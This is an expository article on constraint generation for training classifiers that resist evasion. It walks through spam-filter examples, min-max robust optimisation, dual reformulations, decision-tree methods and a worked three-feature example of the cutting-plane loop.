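# Constraint generation for adversarial learning: training a classifier by adding attacks until none improves on those already found

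## Training a classifier against attackers who adapt

Constraint generation for adversarial learning is a method of training a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, so that it still works when people change their inputs to evade it. The trainer starts with a short list of such changes, fits the classifier to them, searches for the change that would now do the most damage, adds it to the list and fits again. Training stops when the search finds no change more damaging than those already on the list. The method comes from mathematical optimisation, where it has been used since around 1960, and it suits any setting in which someone gains by escaping detection, such as spam, malware or fraud. Most of the early literature is about spam, which is also the easiest case to follow.

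### A spam filter and its loss

A simple filter uses a fixed vocabulary of, say, 1,000 words and represents each message as a list x of 1,000 binary features, each 1 if its word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. A linear filter has one weight per word, collected in w, and a constant b. Its score is f(x) = w·x + b, the constant plus the weights of the words present. The filter classifies a message as malicious if the score is positive and benign otherwise. Each training message has a true label y, which is +1 for malicious and −1 for benign.

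Training uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), to measure how bad a score is. The loss is zero when the score is on the correct side by at least 1, and it rises linearly as the score falls short of that. A spam message with a score of 2 has a loss of 0. At a score of 0.2 the loss is 0.8, although the label is still right, and at −1 it is 2. The hinge loss is never below the error count (1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one), and it is convex in the weights, which makes it far easier to minimise.

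Trainers usually add a regularisation term, a penalty on large weights that discourages a fit to accidents of the training messages. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, write ordinary training as:

minimise over w: Σ over all messages i of ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + δ‖w‖ₚᵖ

Here ℓ is the loss, δ sets the strength of the penalty, and ‖w‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the weights' absolute values when p = 1 and of their squares when p = 2.

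The formula takes for granted that tomorrow's messages will resemble the training set, and a spammer can break that assumption cheaply. Suppose a filter has weights of 1.5 for "free", 1.0 for "winner", −1.2 for "meeting", −0.9 for "agenda" and −0.7 for "regards", with a constant of −0.5. A spammer whose message contains "free" and "winner" can pad it with harmless words:

| Words added | Score | Label | Hinge loss |
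|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0 | malicious | 0 |
| meeting | 0.8 | malicious | 0.2 |
| meeting, agenda | −0.1 | benign | 1.1 |
| meeting, agenda, regards | −0.8 | benign | 1.8 |

The last two rows are evasion attacks: changes to an input, made after training, that lead the classifier to label it benign. (Tampering with the training data itself is a different problem, which goes by the name of poisoning.)

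### Training when the attacker moves second

The trainer commits to a set of weights and the spammer then responds to them. Li and Vorobeychik represent the response as a function O(w, x), which takes the filter's weights and an original malicious message and returns the message that the spammer sends instead. Adversarial training minimises the loss after that response:

minimise over w: Σ over benign i of ℓ(f(xᵢ), −1) + Σ over malicious i of ℓ(f(O(w, xᵢ)), +1) + δ‖w‖ₚᵖ

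Benign senders have no reason to react, so their messages stay the same. Li and Vorobeychik treat each malicious message in the training data as what a separate attacker would send if there were no filter. Training is difficult because the attackers' messages depend on the weights w, so every change to w also changes the messages on which the trainer should evaluate it.

To solve the problem, the trainer has to define O by specifying the attack set A(x) and how the attacker chooses from it. A(x) contains every changed version of x that the attacker can produce, for instance by adding up to 20 words.

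A worst-case attacker picks whatever maximises the classifier's loss. What one side gains the other loses, which makes the contest a zero-sum game, and training becomes a min-max problem:

minimise over w: Σ over benign i of ℓ(f(xᵢ), −1) + Σ over malicious i of [max over x′ in A(xᵢ) of ℓ(f(x′), +1)] + δ‖w‖ₚᵖ

This is the standard form of robust optimisation, which looks for the decision that does best in the worst case. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to a 1973 proposal by Soyster. It is appealing because the trainer needs to know only what attackers can do, not what they want. No attacker who stays within the attack set can push the loss on the training messages above the maximum.

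A self-interested attacker, such as a real spammer with something to sell, typically wants to get past the filter with as few changes as possible, which need not maximise the hinge loss. In the table, such a spammer stops after adding "meeting" and "agenda", because the message then gets through. The worst-case attacker, if allowed three words, also adds "regards", which raises the loss from 1.1 to 1.8. Li and Vorobeychik call the zero-sum model overly conservative for this reason, particularly with losses like the hinge that keep rising past the point of misclassification. A trainer who guards against attacks that no spammer would bother to send may misclassify more legitimate mail. However, modelling the spammer's aims requires getting them right, and it replaces the simple maximum with a second optimisation problem nested inside the first.

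### Why nobody can list the attacks

A(x) is far too large for the trainer to list every message in it and take the maximum directly, as it could with a few dozen. An attacker who changes exactly 5 of 1,000 binary features can produce about 8.25 trillion variants of one message. A computer that scored a million of them per second would need about 95 days to check one message against one filter, and the check would have to be repeated whenever the weights changed. With 20 changes, the number of variants rises to about 3.4 × 10⁴¹.

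Random sampling is unlikely to find the most damaging attack. If that attack is a single combination of five changes, a random sample of a million variants has roughly one chance in eight million of containing it. The trainer therefore needs a way to find harmful attacks directly.

### One attack and one reply

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, found such a way for one common kind of filter. Naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the time, adds up the evidence from each word separately, much as the linear filter above does. Dalvi and colleagues computed the cheapest set of changes that would bring a spam message under the filter's threshold, and assumed that the spammer would make them whenever getting through was worth more than the changes cost. Finding the cheapest set is in general a hard combinatorial problem, but their algorithm solves it to any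 desired precision. When every added word costs the same, the spammer only needs to add the most innocent-looking words first.

Then they computed how the filter should respond. For each incoming message, the new filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have changed into that message. An innocent-looking message therefore becomes suspect if the spammer would have made a lot of spam look just like it.

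They tested the attack and the adapted filter on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They counted blocking a legitimate message as ten times as bad as missing a spam message. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the attack, and all of them once the spammer could add up to 20 words. The adapted filter missed 93 under the same attack and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adapted filter missed 164.

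The 93 is less reassuring than it looks because Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer didn't know the filter had changed and was still attacking the old one. A spammer who studied the new filter might have done much better. Li and Vorobeychik describe the exercise as the first two steps of best-response dynamics, in which each player in turn makes the best reply to the other's latest move.

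Dalvi and colleagues tried further rounds in a simplified form. In each round, the spammer fitted a new naive Bayes model to the current filter's outputs and attacked that model. When the spammer attacked by adding words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two values. This happened because the words added in one round became common in spam, so they no longer indicated legitimate email in the next model. The spammer then stopped using them, and a round later they indicated legitimate email again.

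So the procedure did not search for the best attack on the new filter itself, and it trained each new model only on the latest round's messages. If the earlier disguised messages had stayed in the training data, the filter would have kept treating the abandoned padding words as evidence of spam, and the spammer would have gained less by returning to them. Dalvi and colleagues left open how far the exact sequence of replies could be worked out. They also did not try to directly compute an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own, because the number of available strategies is doubly exponential in the number of features.

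### Finding the few constraints that matter

Constraint generation supplies both the search and the memory. To see how, give each malicious message i an allowance ξᵢ, a number that stands in for its worst-case loss, and rewrite the min-max problem without the inner maximum:

minimise over w and ξ: Σ over benign i of ℓ(f(xᵢ), −1) + Σ over malicious i of ξᵢ + δ‖w‖ₚᵖ

subject to ξᵢ ≥ ℓ(f(x′), +1) for every x′ in A(xᵢ)

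The problem is no smaller than before, because every possible attack now adds one constraint. With 500 spam messages and five changes to each, there are about four quadrillion constraints. But nearly all of them are unnecessary. If the allowance for a message covers an attack with a loss of 1.8, it also covers every attack on that message with a lower loss, so removing the constraints for those milder attacks would not change the solution.

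Helly's theorem, a classical result on convex sets, implies that in a convex problem with d unknowns, some d of the constraints are enough to fix the optimal value. A linear filter with 1,000 weights, one constant and 500 allowances has 1,501 unknowns, so at most 1,501 of the four quadrillion constraints are needed. Nobody knows beforehand which ones, because that depends on the weights the trainer is trying to find.

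The trainer looks for attacks during training. The attack pool is the finite list of attacks found so far, and the master problem is the training problem restricted to that pool. An attack oracle is a procedure that takes the current classifier and an input and returns an attack. An exact oracle always returns the best response, which is the attack that serves the attacker best against that classifier, while an inexact oracle may miss it. The method alternates between solving the master problem and calling the oracle, adding any attacks that exceed their allowances to the pool, until the oracle finds no more of them.

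The technique goes back at least to 1960, when J. E. Kelley published a way to minimise a convex function that may have corners, where methods that rely on smooth slopes fail. A convex function lies on or above each of its tangents, so a few tangents give a crude approximation from below. Kelley's method minimises the approximation, draws a new tangent at the point it finds, and repeats. Each new tangent cuts off a region where the approximation was too low, which is why it is called a "cutting plane". Wolfe (1961), in *Accelerating the Cutting Plane Method for Nonlinear Programming*, described the method as linear programming applied through a sequence of local linearisations. Elhedhli, Goffin and Vial (2000), in *Cutting Plane Methods for Nondifferentiable Optimization*, credit Cheney and Goldstein with the same idea independently. They explain that the full problem has a very large number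 of constraints, so the method uses a subset and generates the rest as needed. The same principle applies to attacks.

Blankenship and Falk brought this closer to the min-max problem in 1976. They studied problems where a constraint g(x, y) ≤ 0 must hold for every y in a set that may be infinite, and proved convergence when the functions are continuous and the sets are compact (closed and bounded, in the usual setting). The filter problem has this form if x is the classifier together with its allowances and y is an attack.

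Machine learning researchers took up constraint generation in the 2000s, at first to train models that predict whole structures, such as the parse of a sentence. In these tasks every wrong structure adds a constraint, and the number of constraints grows exponentially. In *Cutting-Plane Training of Structural SVMs*, Joachims, Finley and Yu (2009) reported that their cutting-plane algorithm was typically several orders of magnitude faster than conventional training methods on large datasets. In *Convex Learning with Invariances*, Teo, Globerson and colleagues (2007) addressed a problem closer to evasion. They trained classifiers to tolerate changes to an input that should not affect its label, using column generation, the counterpart of constraint generation that adds variables instead of constraints. Li and Vorobeychik class this work as a zero-sum approach.

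Mutapcic and Boyd (2009) describe the general method for robust optimisation in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, and say that its ideas are not new. In their numerical trials, about 10 rounds of optimisation and worst-case search were typically enough for a good approximate solution. The evidence for this speed is empirical, and no theorem guarantees it. As Kuhn and colleagues point out, the known bound on the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, so it gives no practical assurance for a filter with 1,000 weights.

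## Choosing between a formula and generated attacks

If the trainer can write the worst attack's loss as a formula in the classifier's weights, there is no need to alternate between searching for attacks and refitting. The formula replaces the inner maximum, so a single training run solves the min-max problem. Whether such a formula exists depends on the shape of the attack set and the kind of classifier, so it is worth checking for one before building an attack search.

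### Small changes to every feature

Suppose the features are continuous, such as word frequencies, and an attacker can raise or lower each by at most ε. With 1,000 features, the attack set is a box with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ corners, but we can derive the worst attack on a linear classifier in a few lines.

If the attacker shifts the input by u, the score changes from f(x) to f(x) + w·u. The hinge loss rises as y·f falls, so the worst shift makes y·w·u as low as possible. That quantity is a sum with one term per feature, y·wⱼ·uⱼ, and the attacker can choose each uⱼ separately. The lowest value of each term is −ε|wⱼ|, which the attacker gets by moving the feature the full ε in the harmful direction. Together the terms come to −ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The worst hinge loss is therefore:

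max(0, 1 − y·f(x) + ε‖w‖₁)

In the spam filter from the previous section, the absolute weights add up to 5.3. If its features were continuous and ε were 0.3, an attacker could lower the score of the message containing "free" and "winner" by 1.59, from 2.0 to 0.41, which gives a loss of 0.59. The formula is convex in the weights, so the trainer can minimise it directly.

Other limits on the attacker lead to similar formulas. Wang, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Mean Robust Optimization*, give the general formula for linear constraints: if some norm of the shift is at most ε, the worst case adds ε times the dual norm of the weights w. The added term is ε times the Euclidean length of w when the limit is on the shift's Euclidean length, and ε times the largest absolute weight when the limit is on the total absolute change.

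These terms look like ordinary regularisation penalties, and Kuhn and colleagues review results showing that some popular penalties can be interpreted as protection against shifts of this kind. But here the term is inside the hinge, so a message whose score is far enough on the correct side adds nothing to the loss, whereas an ordinary penalty grows with the size of the weights regardless of the messages.

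With a nonlinear classifier, the formula is usually only an approximation. For a smooth loss, Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst increase in loss within a small distance ε is about ε times the dual norm of the loss's gradient, with an error that grows at most with the square of ε. They also note that penalizing gradients can make a convex training problem non-convex.

### Deleting up to K features

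In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) studied an attacker who deletes features by setting them to zero. They had in mind spammers who drop telltale words and cameras with dead pixels. The attacker may delete a different set of K features from each input. As with added words, there are too many combinations to list.

The worst deletion is easy to find, though. Feature j contributes cⱼ = y·wⱼ·xⱼ to the correct side of the score, and the attacker's best move is to delete the K features with the largest contributions. In the example message, "free" contributes 1.5 and "winner" 1.0, so with K = 1 the attacker deletes "free", and the score falls from 2.0 to 0.5.

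"The sum of the K largest contributions" is not yet something that a standard solver accepts, because which contributions are largest depends on the weights. Globerson and Roweis get around this in three steps:

1. They write the attacker's choice as a maximisation of Σⱼ αⱼcⱼ, where αⱼ is 1 if the attacker deletes feature j and 0 otherwise, and the αⱼ add up to K.
2. They let each αⱼ take any value between 0 and 1. This does not change the maximum, because a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner of the permitted region and all the corners here are whole numbers.
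3. They replace this maximisation by its dual, a minimisation with the same optimal value: minimise K·z + Σⱼ vⱼ subject to z + vⱼ ≥ cⱼ and vⱼ ≥ 0.

In the dual, z works as a cut-off and vⱼ is the amount by which contribution j exceeds it. For the example with K = 1, a cut-off of 1.0 leaves an excess of 0.5 for "free" and none for "winner", and the total of 1.5 is what the attacker can take away. Any other permitted z and v give a total of at least 1.5. Since the trainer is minimising anyway, z and v can simply join the weights as unknowns in one problem:

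minimise over w, z and v: ½‖w‖² + C Σ over all i of max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ + K zᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ)

subject to zᵢ + vᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢ wⱼ xᵢⱼ and vᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every i and j

C sets how much the loss counts relative to the penalty on large weights. A constant in the score is treated as an extra feature that the attacker cannot delete. The result is a quadratic programme (a quadratic objective with linear constraints), for which good solvers exist. It has roughly one extra variable per feature per message instead of one constraint per attack. Globerson and Roweis considered it feasible for about a thousand messages with a thousand features.

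The same steps cover a spammer who pads a message with up to K harmless words. The contributions are then −wⱼ for each absent word, and z must not be negative. So the attack that opened the previous section, padding with "meeting" and "agenda", also has an exact formula, as long as the attacker is worst-case and every added word counts equally toward K.

Globerson and Roweis compared their classifier with a linear support vector machine, which minimises the ordinary hinge loss plus a penalty. They trained both on only 50 emails at a time. On a public collection of 4,601 emails, their classifier made fewer errors even with no features deleted, perhaps because the support vector machine overfitted. On a second collection, from one researcher's mailbox, it did better with up to about 20 of 185 words deleted. Beyond that, both classifiers did no better than always guessing the more common class.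 They deleted features at random, so these tests do not measure how the classifier performs against a spammer who chooses which words to delete.

Wang and colleagues set out general conditions for this kind of dualisation. The attack set must be convex, and the quantity the attacker maximises must be concave in the attack. The hinge loss is not concave, but it never decreases as y·f falls, so for a linear classifier dualising the score is enough.

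### One minimisation for a decision tree

A decision tree is highly nonlinear. It applies a series of tests, such as whether feature 3 is above 0.4, and the results lead to a leaf that assigns a label. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2022) nevertheless turns the tree's min-max problem into a single minimisation, called ROCT. The attacker can move each feature within a fixed range, as in the box above, and the loss is the number of errors.

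All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same label, so checking the few leaves that an example's box overlaps gives the maximum over infinitely many attacks. The example counts as an error if any of those leaves has the wrong label, and is safe otherwise.

For every example and every question in the tree, ROCT has one yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker can send the example left and another for whether the attacker can send it right. Both can be true at once. Other variables determine which feature each question uses, where its threshold lies and which label each leaf assigns. A solver for problems with whole-number variables then looks for the tree with the fewest errors under attack.

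Vos and Verwer tried several versions of ROCT on eight datasets with three attack strengths each, and gave every method 30 minutes per run. The best version classified 73.5% of test examples correctly under attack on average, compared with 38.8% for an ordinary decision tree and 72.6% for GROOT, their own earlier method, which builds a tree one question at a time. The gap between ROCT and GROOT is smaller than the standard errors, which were about 1.5 points, and the best version of ROCT started from GROOT's tree.

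The formula adds a way to tell how good a tree is. By solving the problem to proven optimality, Vos and Verwer found that GROOT's trees were mostly within 5% of the best possible training score. However, for most datasets they could prove optimality only for trees up to two questions deep. They expect the method to help on datasets with up to a few thousand examples and tens of features, which rules out a filter with a vocabulary of 1,000 words.

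They also offer a useful check to run before any robust training. If two examples with different labels have overlapping boxes, the attacker can move both to the same point, and no classifier can get both right. The largest number of such pairs that share no examples is therefore a minimum number of errors for every classifier. On their diabetes dataset, the robust methods they list individually all scored 64.9% at all three attack strengths, almost exactly the share of the larger class. The attack set probably leaves nothing to learn, so we can learn very little from comparing methods on that dataset.

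### What defeats a formula

The derivations above assume that the attacker's choices are nearly independent, but with substitutions they often aren't. Suppose a spammer has a budget of 3 and can add "meeting" (weight −1.2) or "agenda" (weight −0.9), each of which uses 2 of the budget. The spammer can add only one word, so the score falls by at most 1.2. If fractional choices are allowed, as in the second step of the deletion argument, the spammer can add "meeting" and half of "agenda", and the score falls by 1.65. A formula built on this relaxation still covers every real attack, but it also trains the classifier against impossible ones.

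Rules about which inputs are legal cause the same trouble. A changed malware file must still run, for example, and a rule such as "this feature can appear only if one of those two does" generally gives the feasible region corners with fractional coordinates. An approximation is sometimes acceptable. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008) uses one that linear programming can solve and analyses how tight it is.

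If the attacker is a program that rewrites messages, such as a paraphrasing tool, the trainer can run it but has no equations to approximate or dualise.

Small changes to the problem can also matter. Globerson and Roweis considered an attacker who must delete the same K features from every input. Although this attacker is weaker, the problem is harder because each deletion affects all the losses at once. Training remains convex in the weights, but finding the worst deletion means maximising a convex function, and they saw no efficient way to do this except by trying every combination when K is small. Constraint generation has the same difficulty, because its attack oracle must solve the same maximisation.

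### Speed when both are possible

Even when a formula exists, using it can be slower than generating attacks. In a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008), Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis solve the deletion problem both ways. With n messages and d features, each step of a standard interior-point solver on the quadratic programme takes memory that grows with (n·d)² and time that grows with (n·d)³, so doubling the number of messages makes each step take eight times as long.

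Their alternative is a cutting-plane method. Each round finds the worst deletion for every message by picking out the K largest contributions, then uses the result to tighten a lower bound on the total loss. A round takes time proportional to n·d, and in their experience the method needed at most a few hundred rounds. It also works for other kinds of attack if an efficient algorithm can find the worst one.

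Bertsimas, Dunning and Lubin compared the two methods more broadly in *Reformulation versus Cutting-Planes for Robust Optimization* (2016), using linear problems and problems with some whole-number variables. With polyhedral uncertainty sets, which have flat faces like the box above, neither method was clearly better. With ellipsoidal sets, reformulation was better on the linear problems, but neither was clearly better on those with whole-number variables. Running both methods in parallel until one finished took 50–75% of the time either needed alone. Wang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the two are comparable. The study tested general optimisation problems rather than classifiers, so the scaling argument in *Dataset Shift* is probably a better guide for a large training set.

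### Drawing attacks at random

A third option is to draw many attacks at random and train once on all of them, which requires neither a formula nor a search. Researchers in robust control call this the scenario approach. It has a guarantee that follows from the counting argument in the previous section, where a problem with 1,501 unknowns needed at most 1,501 of its constraints.

Suppose the trainer draws N + 1 random attacks, sets one aside at random and trains on the other N. The attack set aside can exceed its allowance only if it is one of the attacks that determine the solution for all N + 1. At most 1,501 attacks determine that solution, so if the solution is unique, the chance that the attack set aside exceeds its allowance is at most 1,501/(N + 1). With about 150,000 attacks, that chance is at most 1%.

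This guarantee works well against accidents but poorly against spammers, who do not choose attacks at random. With four quadrillion possible attacks, 1% is about 40 trillion that may exceed their allowances, and the guarantee does not limit how damaging they are.

If changes happen by chance, worst-case training can be stricter than necessary. When Globerson and Roweis deleted 50 random pixels from images of handwritten fours and sevens, the classifier trained against only 25 worst-case deletions did best.

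| Situation | Choice it favours |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier, and each feature can move within a small range | Closed formula |
| Linear classifier, up to K separate additions or deletions, about a thousand messages and features | Dual reformulation |
| The same attacks on a much larger training set | Generated attacks |
| Shallow decision tree, box-shaped attacks, small dataset | Single minimisation, as in ROCT |
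| Unequal costs, legality rules, or an attacker available only as a program | Generated attacks |
| Changes that happen by chance | Random sampling |

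## Running the loop against a worst-case attacker

Constraint generation is simplest with a worst-case attacker, because the trainer and the attacker then both score attacks by the classifier's loss.

### The master problem

Let Pᵢ be the attacks found so far on malicious message i, together with the unmodified message. The master problem has the same objective as the full problem in the first section: the benign losses, plus an allowance ξᵢ for each malicious message, plus the penalty δ‖w‖ₚᵖ. Optimisation textbooks call ξᵢ a slack variable. Only the constraints differ, because they cover the pool instead of the whole attack set:

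ξᵢ ≥ ℓ(f(x′), +1) for every x′ in Pᵢ

With the hinge loss, each constraint is equivalent to two simpler ones, ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ξᵢ ≥ 1 − f(x′), which are linear if the filter is. The trainer can rewrite the loss on each benign message in the same way, with its own slack variable and no attacks. The master problem is then a linear programme if p = 1 and a quadratic programme if p = 2, and standard solvers can handle both.

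For example, the padded message in the first section contained "free", "winner", "meeting" and "agenda". It adds this constraint:

ξ ≥ 1 − (w_free + w_winner + w_meeting + w_agenda + b)

At the weights given there, the right-hand side is 1.1. Raising any of the five numbers would lower it, but a higher weight for "meeting" also increases the loss on legitimate messages about meetings. Solving the master problem finds the combination of changes that minimizes the overall objective.

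All the attacks on a message share one slack variable. If ten padded versions each have a loss of 1.1, the master problem counts 1.1 once, because the attacker can send only one of them in place of the original. Retraining treats each version as a separate example, so it would count a total loss of 11.

### One round, step by step

The trainer puts each unmodified malicious message in its own pool and then repeats these steps:

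1. Solve the master problem. This gives a classifier, a slack for each malicious message and an optimal value.
2. Keep the classifier fixed and call the attack oracle on every malicious message.
3. Compute each violation, which is the loss of the new attack minus the slack for that message.
4. Add all the violations to the master problem's optimal value. The total is the classifier's objective under attack. If it is the lowest so far, save the classifier.
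5. Add every attack whose violation exceeds a small tolerance to the pool. If there are none, stop and return the saved classifier.
6. Go back to step 1, starting the solver from the previous solution.

An attack already in the pool cannot cause a violation, because its constraint keeps the slack at least as large as its loss, so each round either adds a new attack or ends the loop. If the attack set is finite, the loop must end.

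Mutapcic and Boyd prove convergence for infinite attack sets using distances between solutions. Suppose an attack exceeds its slack by more than some amount V in one round. All later solutions must satisfy that attack's constraint. If small changes to the classifier and slacks have only a limited effect on any constraint, each later solution must be at least some minimum distance from the one that failed. A bounded region has room for only finitely many points that far apart, so the violations must eventually fall below V. The argument also rules out the endless alternation that Dalvi and colleagues saw when they retrained on only the latest attacks. The proof doesn't require a convex problem, although convexity is usually what makes the master problem solvable.

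The trainer can choose how many attacks to collect before solving again. Teo and colleagues solve again as soon as one message yields a violation, so they search for the next message's attack using the updated classifier. Joachims and colleagues found it more efficient to wait for 100 constraints, because the solver was taking much of the time. But the total in step 4 is valid only if the same classifier is used for every message, so a trainer who solves again partway through the messages needs a separate full pass to compute it.

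### Why the optimum lies between two bounds

Let V* be the lowest objective any classifier can achieve when every attack in the attack set is allowed. Each round gives a lower and an upper bound on V*.

The master problem's optimal value is a lower bound on V*. The best possible classifier, with each message's slack set to the classifier's worst-case loss on that message, satisfies the constraints for all attacks and has objective value V*. The master problem's constraints are a subset of these, so this solution satisfies them too, and the master problem's minimum is at most V*.

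An exact oracle finds the largest loss that any attack on each message can cause. Keeping the current classifier and raising each message's slack to that loss gives a solution that satisfies the constraints for all attacks, so its objective is an upper bound on V*.

Both bounds use the same classifier, so the benign losses and the penalty on the weights cancel when we subtract one from the other:

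upper bound − lower bound = Σ over malicious i of (worst loss on message i − ξᵢ)

The gap is therefore the sum of the violations. If no constraint is violated, the two bounds meet and the classifier is optimal. Joachims and colleagues prove a version of this with a tolerance ε. When their algorithm stops, its objective is no higher than the true optimum, and raising the slack by ε satisfies every constraint.

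The lower bound is valid only if the master problem is solved globally. For a linear classifier with a convex loss and penalty, every local minimum is also global, so this is rarely an issue. With a neural network, however, training can stop at a local minimum that isn't global. If the master problem's true minimum is 0.3 and V* is 0.4, but training stops at 0.5, then 0.5 is not a lower bound on V*.

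The upper bound holds no matter how the trainer found the classifier, but only if the oracle is exact. If the search misses the worst attack on some message, the total from step 4 is too low and may fall below V*.

New constraints can only remove options, so the lower bound never falls from one round to the next. The upper bound can rise or fall, which is why step 4 saves the best classifier so far.

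### An example with three features

The whole loop can be worked by hand for a filter with three features and two training messages. The score is w·x − 1, with the constant fixed. The benign message is (0,0,0), which always scores −1 and therefore has zero loss. The malicious message is (1,1,1), and the attacker may delete one feature. The objective is 0.1‖w‖₁ + ξ. (The deletion formula in the previous section would solve this problem directly.)

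A malicious message has zero hinge loss if its score is at least 1, which requires the weights of its remaining features to add up to at least 2. If they add up to less, the loss is 2 minus their sum.

In round 1, the pool contains only (1,1,1). A total weight of 2 gives a penalty of 0.2. A smaller total would be worse, because reducing it by 0.1 lowers the penalty by 0.01 but raises the loss by 0.1. Many solutions are equally good, and a simplex solver, which moves between the corners of the permitted region, might return (2,0,0). The attacker then deletes feature 1. The remaining weights add up to 0, so the loss is 2 and the upper bound is 0.2 + 2 = 2.2.

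Round 2 adds (0,1,1) to the pool, so the second and third weights must now add up to 2. The solver can meet this constraint with (0,2,0) at the same objective value, and the attacker deletes feature 2. In round 3, only (0,0,2) satisfies both deletion constraints with an objective value of 0.2, and the attacker deletes feature 3.

| Round | Attack added before solving | Weights | Lower bound | Worst attack | Its loss | Upper bound |
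|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | (2,0,0) | 0.2 | (0,1,1) | 2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | (0,1,1) | (0,2,0) | 0.2 | (1,0,1) | 2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | (1,0,1) | (0,0,2) | 0.2 | (1,1,0) | 2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | (1,1,0) | (1,1,1) | 0.3 | any | 0 | 0.3 |

In round 4, every pair of weights must add up to at least 2 − ξ. Adding the three constraints gives a total weight of at least 3 − 1.5ξ, so the objective is at least 0.3 + 0.85ξ. The minimum is 0.3, at ξ = 0 with weights (1,1,1). After any one deletion, the remaining weights still add up to 2, so no constraint is violated and the loop ends.

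The first three classifiers are worse than setting all weights to zero, which gives a loss of 2 and an objective of 2.0. The classifier (2,0,0), for example, has an objective of 2.2. The lower bound stays at 0.2 for three rounds before it reaches 0.3, so a stalled lower bound doesn't mean the loop is almost done.

### Avoiding extreme solutions

The problem starts with the choice of (2,0,0) in round 1. Any non-negative weights that sum to 2 would have solved the master problem equally well, including the central solution (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). With those weights, deleting any one feature leaves 4/3, so the loss is 2/3 and the upper bound is about 0.87. The lower bound is still 0.2. The central solution does better because it doesn't rely on any one feature, even though the pool doesn't yet contain deletions that would penalise such reliance.

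Choosing the centre once does not fix the problem. If the trainer adds only the attack that deletes feature 1, the optimal solutions in round 2 give that feature no weight. The central one is (0,1,1), with an upper bound of 1.2. In round 3, the only optimal solution is again (0,0,2), with an upper bound of 2.2. The trainer would still have the classifier saved in round 1, but neither later round would have improved on it. If the oracle had returned all three tied attacks in round 1, the next solution would have been (1,1,1).

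Stabilised methods keep the master problem from moving too far in one round. The proximal version described by Mutapcic and Boyd adds a penalty γ‖w − w_previous‖² for moving away from the previous solution. We can try it on the example with γ = 0.3, starting from the central solution and adding one attack per round:

| Round | Plain weights | Plain upper bound | Proximal weights | Proximal upper bound |
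|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 0) | 2.20 | (0.67, 0.67, 0.67) | 0.87 |
| 2 | (0, 2, 0) | 2.20 | (0.50, 1.00, 1.00) | 0.75 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 2) | 2.20 | (0.75, 0.83, 1.25) | 0.70 |
| 4 | (1, 1, 1) | 0.30 | (0.96, 1.04, 1.08) | 0.31 |

The proximal version saves no rounds here, but it would leave the trainer with a much better classifier if training had to stop early. However, it loses the automatic lower bound. In round 4 its objective without the proximal penalty is 0.308, above the true optimum of 0.3. To recover a lower bound, the trainer has to solve the master problem without the penalty. In round 4 that solution is also the optimal classifier, because the pool already contains all three deletions.

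Mutapcic and Boyd say that the proximal method converges for any positive γ, but that γ affects the speed. They tested the method on a problem with 50 variables and 100 uncertain constraints, using a γ they found by experiment. With an exact oracle, the method converged very quickly.

They also describe a barrier version, which penalises solutions that come close to violating a constraint. The penalty is −κ times the sum of the logarithms of the room left in each constraint. In the example, such a barrier treats the three features alike, so it produces equal weights in round 1. With K constraints, the barrier solution's objective is at most κK above the master problem's optimum, so subtracting κK from the barrier solution's objective gives a lower bound on that optimum.

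Mehrotra and Papp (2013), in *A cutting surface algorithm for semi-infinite convex programming*, build centring into the master problem itself. Instead of minimising the objective, their master problem looks for the largest number σ such that:

- the objective is at least σ below the best upper bound so far
- every constraint found so far holds with some room to spare, in proportion to σ.

If the oracle finds a violated constraint, the trainer adds it. Otherwise, the solution becomes the new best one and lowers the upper bound by at least σ. The method stops when σ is zero, because no improvement is left. Each constraint has a centring parameter that sets how much slack it must have. Setting all these parameters to zero gives ordinary constraint generation.

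The case for central methods is stronger in theory than in the available tests on classifiers. *A Simple Method for Convex Optimization in the Oracle Model* (Dadush, Hojny and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard loop as typically fast but sometimes unstable. It calls the analytic-centre method, which queries the oracle at a central point of the region still under consideration, more stable and better understood. In the paper's tests, however, the analytic-centre method struggled to finish any problem within 500 rounds, while the standard loop needed about 92 on average for LPBoost, which trains a classifier by combining many simple ones.

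The analytic-centre method tended to find a good solution early but then failed to close the remaining gap. Similarly, the central start in the example gives a decent classifier but doesn't reduce the number of rounds. Dadush and colleagues used simple implementations and counted rounds rather than running time, so a more refined version could do better. Still, it seems sensible to run the plain loop first, save the best classifier, and add a proximal or barrier term only if the upper bound fluctuates widely.

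### Starting from the previous solution

Consecutive master problems differ by only a few constraints, so solving each one from scratch repeats most of the work. A warm start begins from the previous solution instead. That solution violates the new attacks' constraints, but the trainer can make it feasible without changing the weights by raising each affected slack to the new attack's loss.

Mutapcic and Boyd measured the effect of warm starts in the barrier version on their 50-variable problem. Twenty rounds took 622 Newton steps (the basic step of the solver) without warm starts and 124 with them, including 32 for the first round, which had no earlier solution to use. They caution that this works well only if κ is not too small. In their experience, the whole optimisation with warm starts takes perhaps three or four times as much computation as solving the problem once without any uncertainty.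 That figure excludes the search for attacks, which may well take more computation than the optimisation for a filter with many messages.

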